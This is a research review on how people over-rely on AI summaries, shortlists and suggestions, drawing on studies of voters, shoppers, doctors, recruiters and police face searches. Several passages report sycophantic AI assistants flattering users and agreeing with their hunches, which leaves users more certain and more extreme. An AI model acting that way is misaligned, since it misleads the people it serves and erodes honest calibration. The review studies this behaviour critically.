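Current systems search the live web and cite sources, and they make fewer mistakes than earlier ones. Their error rate is hard to generalize because it varies by product and question. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 US midterms and found that their answers to common voter questions were incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy had improved.

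People can still learn a good deal from conversational AI. In the week before the 2024 UK election, 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI to look for political information relevant to their choice, according to a national survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). In the paper's randomised trials with 2,858 people, talking to an AI raised political knowledge about as much as searching the web did. This is good evidence against the view that AI search generally leaves people worse informed.

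But average accuracy can hide the pattern seen in the car experiment, where people did as well with AI search as with links except when it failed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) makes the same point about the wider research. It cites several controlled experiments in which AI and web search gave similar average accuracy, and others in which people did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, or checked fewer facts on medical questions when they had access to AI. Google users click on links less often when an AI summary appears, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center report cited in *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026). Saving people those clicks is often the purpose of a summary and does no harm when the summary is right, but it leaves fewer people able to notice when it is wrong.

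### One-sided summaries

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement, by leaving out half of what the sources say. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,004 US adults. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, of which four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

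People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Both effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they are notable because the summary contained only information already on the page.

The summaries had less consistent effects on what people planned to do and which policies they supported. Harm summaries shifted both by about a third of a point. Benefit summaries had no statistically significant effect on either when Xu and colleagues tested them separately. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions, policy views or trust in the summary. This resembles the earlier finding that the position of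 Covid search results changed what people clicked on but not what they trusted.

People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. Since the summary added text, it may have taken attention away from the twelve balanced results. If so, it worked much as a slanted ranking does, by changing what people read. The trial had no human-written summary for comparison, so it can't show that using AI made any difference. Participants also couldn't click on the results, and the web addresses were invented, which removed the cues that might have made them look further.

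In a chat, the slant can also come from the assistant's attitude to the user. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The researchers varied whether the search information favoured or opposed the system, and whether the assistant's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering to the user). Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

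In the summary trial, people who trusted AI more were generally more persuaded by it, but in the voting experiment, prior trust in AI weakened the effect of biased content. A warning not to trust AI may therefore help less than one would hope. Familiarity with the subject gave some protection in both studies, though in the summary trial it protected mainly against summaries of benefits. People usually search for things they don't already know, so they may lack this protection.

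### Choosing from an AI's shortlist

In Citation Labs' study *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper*, 48 people researched major purchases, such as a laptop or car insurance, using ordinary Google search and Google's AI Mode, which answers in prose. In AI Mode, 74% chose the item ranked first and 64% clicked on nothing. Citation Labs has a commercial interest in these figures because it is a marketing firm that advises brands on how to appear in AI answers.

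The 74% is less dramatic than it sounds because Citation Labs asked people to name two or three finalists, not one winner. Someone who picked two items at random from a list of five would include the top one 40% of the time. The purchases were also imaginary, several were on behalf of a friend, and the firm warns against treating its percentages as estimates for the whole population. The study is still useful for what people said as they worked. One participant relied on the AI without much trust in it, saying that without it "I'd have to go blind" and hoping that the information was right.

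Offering several options lets the user compare them, but whether this helps depends on which options the assistant includes. In the mathematical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an assistant recommends two products, one of which is the best available for the buyer, yet comparing the two can lead her to choose the worse one. This result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The number of options also matters. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cut its list of recommended items from six to four after participants in a pilot experiment felt overwhelmed.

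The model that draws up the shortlist may itself be influenced by the order in which it sees products. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent picked the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and about 65% of the time when it had little else to go on. But *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave models three products at a time and found that products listed first were usually less likely to be chosen, by about 31 percentage points for GPT-5. A product's position in a list the user never sees can therefore affect whether the user is shown it.

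### How the assistant's manner affects reliance

The wording of a wrong answer can affect how many people it misleads. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to the summary of their results in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), users were less likely to over-rely on incorrect answers that came with such phrases, though the effect depended on the wording. First-person doubt worked better than an impersonal "it's not clear". Such phrases help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If an assistant hedges every answer, people can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check, and they may reject good ones.

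*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Citing sources, which gives readers somewhere else to check the answer, was associated with less over-reliance, and so were visible contradictions in the explanation.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to research showing that citations can raise trust even when the cited page gives the claim little support. The effect probably depends on whether readers open the link, because readers who only see that a citation exists may feel that someone has already checked it, while opening the link lets them discover a bad one.

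Agreement with the user is harder to guard against because it feels like confirmation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) starts from people's tendency to test their ideas by looking for cases that fit. They often type search terms that narrowly reflect what they already suspect. If the system then returns matching material, they mistake a biased sample for strong evidence.

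Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that her hunch is right. An honest assistant would agree with 90% of correct hunches and 30% of wrong ones. Its agreement is three times as likely if she is right, so she should raise her estimate to 75%. A sycophantic assistant agrees with 90% of hunches whether they are right or wrong, so its agreement is no evidence and she should stay at 50%. If she mistakes it for the honest one but otherwise reasons correctly, she will go to 75% anyway, or to 96% if she asks in three different ways and counts each reply as separate evidence.

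She may find that assumption hard to correct. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments on political attitudes in which agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A company that relied on users to report slanted answers would therefore get complaints about disagreeable answers rather than agreeable ones.

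### What developers promise

These choices affect how much people rely on an assistant, so its developer's aims matter. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The company released the current version on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that this document "plays a crucial role in our training process".

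OpenAI and Anthropic have similar standards for how their models treat uncertainty. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic wants Claude to be truthful and calibrated, so its confidence should match how likely it is to be right. A reader could hold either company to this standard by checking whether the answers its model calls probable are right most of the time.

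OpenAI's term for user autonomy is "human agency", which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her those assumptions and lets her correct them. That would help with a ranked shortlist, because she could see why one offer came first and object to the reason. Users can also ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they want to hear it.

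Anthropic's constitution addresses dependence more directly. In the January 2026 version, whether it is fine for someone to rely on Claude depends largely on whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming can reasonably leave the code to Claude. This test is sensible but hard to apply to search, because most people would endorse relying on a tool that is nearly always right, and the participants in the car experiment who chose the wrong car didn't know there was anything to reflect on.

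There is much less evidence on whether models comply, and the tests described here are run by developers on their own models, against their own rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Fox News' *ChatGPT will now combat bias with new measures put forth by OpenAI* reports that in 2025 the company began assembling difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each principle. Anthropic has a "Constitutional Adherence" evaluation that covers honesty. Its stated purpose, according to a set of online notes titled *Claude's Constitution*, is to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the document.

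Outside critics have found the rules hard to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic gives little detail about how the constitution is used in Claude's training, and avoids discussing possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to the company and its commitment to an environment in which people can trust information.

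Even full compliance with the rules would not determine how much people over-rely on these systems, because the rules govern only what the model writes, not how readers act on it. In the second car experiment, the highlighting accurately signaled doubt, but more than 40% of the people in the groups that had it still chose the wrong car.

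## How far do doctors and recruiters follow a wrong ranking?

Most participants in the search experiments were students or crowd workers with little at stake. Doctors know their subject and their decisions affect patients, so we might expect them to resist bad advice better. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors real cases with advice that is sometimes wrong. There is much less research on recruiters.

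### A list of ten diagnoses

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, ran the clinical experiment closest to the recruiter's situation. Twenty-two physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 16 case descriptions and had two minutes per case to write up to three likely diagnoses. The cases were real patients who had answered an AI system's questions about their symptoms, seen a doctor and been admitted to hospital within a day. Every physician read the medical history that the system had compiled, and eleven of them, chosen at random, also saw its top ten diagnoses. The researchers picked the cases so that this list included the correct diagnosis in eight of them and omitted it in the other eight.

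An answer counted as correct if any of the physician's diagnoses was right.

| | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the AI's list (8 cases) | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Correct diagnosis missing from the AI's list (8 cases) | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All 16 cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The list seems to have helped physicians when it contained the right diagnosis and hurt them when it didn't, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. But with so few physicians, none of the differences is statistically significant. The list explains at most part of the drop from 84.1% to 30.7%, because the second set of cases was harder and physicians who never saw the list also did far worse on it.

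A bad list can lead a physician to adopt a wrong diagnosis, to miss the right one, or both. Harada and colleagues counted an answer as an error of commission when every diagnosis the physician wrote was a wrong one from the list. This happened in 26 of 176 answers, or 14.8%. The list can't have caused all these errors, since physicians also think of plausible wrong diagnoses on their own.

In the eight cases where the list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians with the list missed it in 61 of 88 answers, and those without the list missed it in 54 of 88. This suggests that the list caused about 8 extra misses per 100 answers, but the trial is too small to rule out a true figure of zero, or one more than twice as large.

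The two counts overlap, because a physician who fills all three spaces with wrong diagnoses from the list has no space left for the right one. A recruiter who fills five interview slots from the top of a bad ranking likewise makes both mistakes at once.

In a second paper on the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), Harada and colleagues counted how many of the physicians' diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list. The share was 70.2% among physicians who saw the list and 55.1% among those who didn't, which suggests that the list changed at least 15 in every 100 diagnoses. The difference was smallest for the diagnosis that a physician considered most likely (10 percentage points) and largest for the third (19 points). Many physicians probably had one idea of their own and used the list to fill the remaining spaces. When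 the list lacked the correct diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses made by physicians who saw it still matched it, about 15 points more than among physicians who hadn't seen it.

The trial compared giving physicians a list of ten diagnoses with giving them no list, so it measured the effect of the list as a whole. It can't show whether the order mattered, for example whether physicians preferred the first diagnosis to the tenth.

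### A single wrong suggestion

In many clinical experiments, doctors see a single suggestion instead of a list. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

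| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. They still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

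The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but there is no figure for radiologists working alone. Wrong suggestions presumably account for only part of the gap, because right suggestions would have raised accuracy on some images. If the radiologists would have scored a hypothetical 65% unaided, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45. The scale also has more than two categories, so a radiologist who gave a wrong rating hadn't necessarily adopted the one on the screen.

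Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. In screening, that mistake would probably lead to a needless follow-up test and some weeks of worry, which is serious but less so than a missed cancer.

Advice from a large language model can mislead doctors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians could consult a model on six cases. One group got the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which evidently didn't fully protect them. Because everyone had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it helped.

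Sánchez also cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. Some of doctors' apparent overreliance on AI may therefore come from a general willingness to take advice, which helps them when the adviser is good.

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists also saw a single AI estimate, and they worked under time pressure on half of the images. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct answers for wrong ones more often, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, and they relied more on the AI throughout.

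### Cancers that the system misses

A doctor can examine a wrong suggestion and reject it, but when a system overlooks a cancer, the doctor has no suggestion to examine.

The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, reports a study published in July 2026. Ten people who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 cases alone, then assessed them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100, so its output was neither a ranked list nor a single suggestion. It had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% when working alone and 39% with the tool.

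Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers paid slightly less attention to these images when they had the tool. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Such small changes probably don't explain a 32-point fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at the right place and judged it harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

In another 14 cases, the tool marked something harmless on the image of a healthy breast. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, compared with 21% alone, whereas they would have done worse with the tool if they had simply followed its marks. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers flagged a harmless area when working alone. Only two did so with the tool, even though it displayed three marks, the highest of which scored 35.

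Both results could come from readers taking a low score, or no mark at all, as a sign that an area is fine. They would then raise fewer false alarms and miss more of the cancers that the tool missed. The applicant at number 57 is in much the same position as an unmarked cancer. The recruiter's screen doesn't label number 57 unsuitable, but a recruiter can easily read a low rank that way.

This was a small pilot study, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with errors. It is still valuable because the errors came from a real product and each reader's results can be compared with their unaided performance.

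### Ten applicants on a dashboard

In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) gave 93 people a mock recruitment dashboard that ranked ten job applicants. Participants believed an AI had assessed the applicants. They had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five, first for a job as head of marketing and then for one as branch manager at a psychosocial facility. In each task, the researchers had ranked two applicants too high and one too low. Participants had to open the applicants' detailed profiles to find these mistakes.

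In the first task, 36 people looked at the top-ranked applicant more than at any other, and in the second task 20 did. If rank had made no difference, about nine would have done so. Applicants ranked eighth to tenth got less attention than those in the middle. In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant opened no detailed profiles and relied on the overview page with its scores. Each of those 31 selections contained at least one error.

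Among the people who did open profiles, those who divided their attention more evenly chose better. The relationship was modest. Evenness of attention, gender, instructions and the way the dashboard displayed its scores together accounted for about 11% of the variation in how well people chose. Malin and colleagues didn't assign anyone to search evenly, so more careful people may both search more evenly and choose better.

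Malin and colleagues suggest that employers show applicants unranked or in random order. The advice may be good, but the experiment didn't test it, because everybody saw a ranking. People might look most at the first applicant in any list, even an unranked one. Looking most at the top applicant also isn't over-reliance in itself, since a sceptical recruiter checking the software might start with the person it rated best. The 31 selections made without opening a profile are better evidence of over-reliance.

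Some participants read beforehand that they were responsible for their decision and would have to justify it, and others read that the system might make errors. Neither message changed the link between searching evenly and choosing well, but the people warned about errors opened more of the material.

It is hard to say what this means for a working recruiter. Nine in ten participants were full-time students, and their average age was 23. They had no real vacancy to fill and would never meet the person they chose. But they had only ten applicants and enough time to look at all of them, whereas a recruiter with 200 applications has a much stronger reason to stop near the top.

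### Do these results carry over to experts at work?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that automation bias may be largely a product of how researchers recruit participants. In their survey of studies on AI systems that explain their advice, nine found evidence of automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise, but on tasks that weren't part of their job. Three gave experts something like their real work and found much weaker evidence. The survey's subtotals add up to ten rather than nine, so these counts are approximate. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

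This is convincing for crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. It is less convincing for the mammography experiments, in which people who read such images for a living did badly. Ziadeh and Knoche also point out that most of the studies that found bias asked participants to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is in front of them. The studies therefore differed in task as well as in type of participant. A study that found no bias may also have been too small to detect it.

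Still, even a radiologist in an experiment knows that no patient will suffer from her mistakes, and she can't order another scan or ask a colleague. The survey's criticism may apply to her too, though less strongly.

Sánchez also objects that the system in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The same could be said of most experiments of this kind.

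| Experiment | What participants saw | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | Ranked list of ten diagnoses | Correct diagnosis missing in 8 of 16 cases |
| Malin and colleagues | Ranked list of ten applicants | 3 of 10 applicants misranked |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Single suggestion | 12 of 40 cases |
| Language model trial described by Sánchez | Written suggestions | Planted errors in 3 of 6 cases |
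| Mammogram study reported by AuntMinnie | Scored marks on an image | 28 of 60 cases |

A high error rate increases the total damage. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists got 79.7% of images right with good advice and 19.8% with bad advice. At those rates, their overall accuracy would be 61.7% with a system that was wrong 30% of the time and 76.7% with one that was wrong 5% of the time.

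But a study in which the AI is often wrong may understate how readily people accept a given piece of wrong advice. People who keep catching a system's mistakes have reason to trust it less, and a doctor whose software makes one mistake a month doesn't get that warning. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for injuries on X-rays of the arm and hand, with help from an AI that was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations in the test set. The AI's feedback generally improved their accuracy when it was right but not when it was wrong, and their stated trust in it fell during the study.

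Systems in use can also be worse than their reputation. The AI that Rainey and colleagues used had performed well on its developers' test images but got only 12 of 21 hospital images right. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

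The 50% failure rate in the diagnosis trial was realistic for patients who are hospitalized unexpectedly. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, an observational study of a similar system in use, found that only half of the system's top-ten lists included the correct diagnosis. These patients are probably harder to diagnose than most, so the lists may do better in general. In the same study, diagnostic errors were twice as common when the list included the correct diagnosis as when it didn't. Over-reliance would not predict this, but the difference was not statistically significant.

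The best field evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of having two people read each image. Sánchez reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the AI-supported group did no worse.

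This is important evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the experiments. If radiologists were overlooking many cancers because the AI hadn't marked them, many of those cancers should have turned up later as interval cancers. But a good overall result can hide over-reliance. The invented recruiter's accuracy rose even though she accepted 70% of the software's wrong advice. Similarly, radiologists in the trial may have missed some cancers they would have caught without the AI, while finding a larger number they would otherwise have missed.

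There is good evidence from the experiments that experts can follow wrong advice on their own kind of task, and from the Swedish trial that patients can benefit anyway. Totals for a whole screening programme don't show how often a working doctor accepts a particular wrong suggestion. There is even less evidence about recruiters.

### Rejecting good advice

Doctors also reject correct advice. In the diagnosis trial, physicians whose list included the correct diagnosis left it out of their answer in 14 of 88 cases (15.9%). Harada and colleagues call these "omission errors", but they are a form of under-reliance, since the system had supplied the answer. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, when the screen showed the correct rating, inexperienced radiologists gave a different one 20.3% of the time, and very experienced radiologists 17.7%.

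These rates are much lower than the error rates under wrong advice, but they apply to many more cases. Suppose the system in the mammography experiment were wrong 5% of the time and the inexperienced radiologists behaved as before. In every 100 images, they would make about 19 mistakes after seeing a correct suggestion and about 4 after seeing a wrong one. As a system improves, under-reliance can become the bigger problem. An employer who responds to automation bias by telling staff to be more sceptical could then make their decisions worse. Sánchez notes that doctors could face a malpractice claim for either following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

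A trial of GPT-4 is often taken as a case of under-reliance. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, some with conventional reference material alone and others with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it could apparently have done much better by copying its answers.

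However, as Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure why they gained so little. They may have under-relied on the model, dismissing correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or they may instead have asked it poor questions and never received the answers that scored 92%.

### What experience protects against

More experienced doctors are generally better at rejecting wrong suggestions. In the diagnosis trial, interns made errors of commission in 25.0% of their answers, residents in 12.5% and attending physicians, the most senior group, in 9.4%. Among the pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their own unaided estimates.

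The contrast was sharper in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable when working alone but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. One of the false marks was on an infundibulum, a harmless widening where one vessel branches off another, which a specialist who has seen many of them can dismiss on sight.

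Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint, report what looks like the largest difference of all between trainees and fully trained clinicians. They asked 21 clinicians to assess children's records for signs of autism, with and without software that suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.7%. The published percentages imply only ten such decisions, with trainees getting none of four right and trained clinicians four of six. When the suggestion was right, the trained clinicians did slightly worse than the trainees, with 9 of 16 correct decisions against 11 of 16. The numbers are far too small to establish a pattern, but someone who readily overrules a system will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

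Part of the advantage may come from how experienced doctors work, as well as from what they know. In the diagnosis trial, most residents and attending physicians told Harada and colleagues that they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the AI's list. Most interns said they had turned to the list right after reading the case, so they may have had no diagnosis of their own to compare it with.

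It is less clear that experience protects people from missing what a system leaves out. The mammogram readers who missed so many unmarked cancers already read such images for the health service. They had found most of those cancers when they worked alone, so they evidently had the skill to see them. Experts can use their knowledge to judge a mark on the screen, but they have to decide for themselves to search the rest of the image.

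Long use of AI may also weaken skills gained through experience. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the decline, because the study compared two periods without a control group. If the decline is real, a hospital can't assume that its senior staff will remain as good at catching the system's errors as they were when it arrived.

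Experience may protect recruiters less than radiologists from following a wrong ranking, because recruiters rarely find out whether they were right about the applicants they passed over. Radiologists can learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether they read an image correctly, including some images that the software had rated as harmless.

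## What happens when police search a face database and get a list of candidates?

A police face search produces a ranked list of candidates, and police have arrested innocent people whose faces appeared on one. The people most at risk are near the top of the list, whereas a bad ranking in recruitment mostly harms people near the bottom, whose applications nobody reads.

### From a photograph to a suspect

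A search begins with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with every face in a database, often of mugshots and driving licence photos, and gives each one a similarity score. It then lists the highest-scoring faces in order. A human reviewer compares them with the probe image and decides which, if any, shows the same person. A second reviewer may check that decision. If a candidate passes review, an investigator receives the name and should look for evidence connecting that person to the crime.

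Agencies vary in how carefully they carry out these steps. In Detroit, analysts have to verify any match and get a supervisor's approval, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The city's police department described a policy with three independent sign-offs in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Elsewhere, the person running the search may have no training. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

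Extra reviews also help less than one might expect, because the same resemblance can mislead everyone who looks at the same two photographs. The reviewers' approvals are therefore not independent evidence.

If the software is set to return the eight closest faces, it returns eight even when the culprit isn't in the database, and in that case all eight people are innocent. A search can return no candidates if the software only lists faces above a minimum similarity score.

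### How often is a candidate the culprit?

Suppose police search a database of 10 million faces, using software that wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. That sounds very accurate, but each search involves 10 million comparisons, so it will produce about 10 false candidates. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database half the time, and that the software finds him in 90% of those cases. He will then be on the list in 45 searches out of 100. The lists from those 100 searches will contain about 1,000 false candidates and 45 culprits, so the chance that a candidate drawn at random is the right person is

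45 ÷ (1,000 + 45) ≈ 4%

These figures are illustrative, but 90% is plausible. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports that one commercial system put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time in a 2014 test on 1.6 million mugshots. Software has improved since then, but police often have to search with much worse pictures.

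A bigger database doesn't solve the problem. Doubling it to 20 million faces would double the false candidates to about 20 per search. Even if the culprit were certain to be in it, a candidate picked at random would be the culprit only about 4% of the time (0.9 ÷ 20.9).

The top candidate is more likely to be the culprit than one picked at random from the list, because the culprit usually looks more like his own photograph than like a stranger's. But only 45% of lists include him. If he came first on 80% of those, the top candidate would be the culprit in 36% of searches, and even a perfect ranking could not raise that figure above 45%. A very high score can justify more confidence if strangers almost never get one. With a blurred or shadowed probe image, though, the culprit's own photograph may score no higher than a stranger's.

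### How well reviewers weed out lookalikes

White and colleagues tested people on a task from the Australian passport office, which uses face searches to catch people applying under a second name. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and eight candidates that the software had selected from a database of more than a million. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick him out or decide he wasn't there.

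Passport officers who did such checks in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained participants 47.6%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time. Years of service at the passport office made no difference, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

The specialists missed matching faces about as often as everyone else, but they were less likely to pick the wrong person, the mistake that matters most for a wrongful arrest. The test doesn't give an error rate for police work. Passport photographs are much clearer than most security footage, but the adults' photographs were almost ten years apart, and police reviewers may have more than 18 seconds. More generally, White and colleagues point out that software searching a large database can find strangers who look so alike that the reviewer's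 job becomes harder.

A police reviewer also knows that the software selected every face on the list. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how an earlier verdict affects people's judgement. They showed pairs of faces to volunteers and analysed the responses of 343 of them. Some volunteers saw no verdict, while others saw a label saying that a computer or a person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels carried no information, because each pair appeared with both verdicts.

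| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. The computer's verdicts and the human ones had the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), an earlier study with a similar design, found that people were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when they were given no verdict.

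These volunteers judged single pairs. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 members of the public short candidate lists, each with three faces, none of them the culprit's. On one list, the faces had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the culprit, but they were no more likely to pick it as the match. On the other list, one randomly chosen man supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. He received 51% of the identifications, about twice as many as either of the other two.

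Showing criminal history on a candidate list may therefore be more dangerous than showing a score, but race complicates the comparison. The faces with scores were all white and the faces with life stories were all Black, while most participants were white, and people generally find it harder to tell apart faces of another race. It may be more worrying that 74% of participants identified an innocent man on the first list and 57% did on the second, although they could answer "none of them".

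### Fingerprint examiners and the order of the list

Fingerprint searches produce the same kind of list, and researchers have tested how its order affects experts at work. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) added test lists to the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, who didn't know they were taking part in a study. Each examiner received 160 marks of the kind found at crime scenes, with 10 or 20 candidate prints for each. Most lists did not contain the right print. In the others, Dror and Wertheim placed it at or near the top or bottom.

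Examiners failed to identify the right print in 27% of cases, either ruling it out or calling the comparison inconclusive. The print's position in the list made no overall difference to this rate. But examiners spent longer on the right print when it was at the top, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss it lower down. Position may have mattered so little because the rules required a verdict on every candidate, whereas the recruiter with 200 applications could stop after ten.

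The examiners also made 49 false identifications in 55,200 comparisons. Dror and Wertheim classed 37 of these as possible clerical errors, such as clicking the wrong button. With or without those 37, the false identifications clustered in the first two places on the list. The software had put the most similar wrong prints at the top, where even an examiner who ignored rank would make most mistakes, so the clustering doesn't by itself show that examiners trusted the ranking. The best evidence for an effect of rank comes from lists of 20 that contained the right print. Examiners made only four false identifications on these, and in all four they chose a print ranked above the right one.

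### When a witness confirms the match

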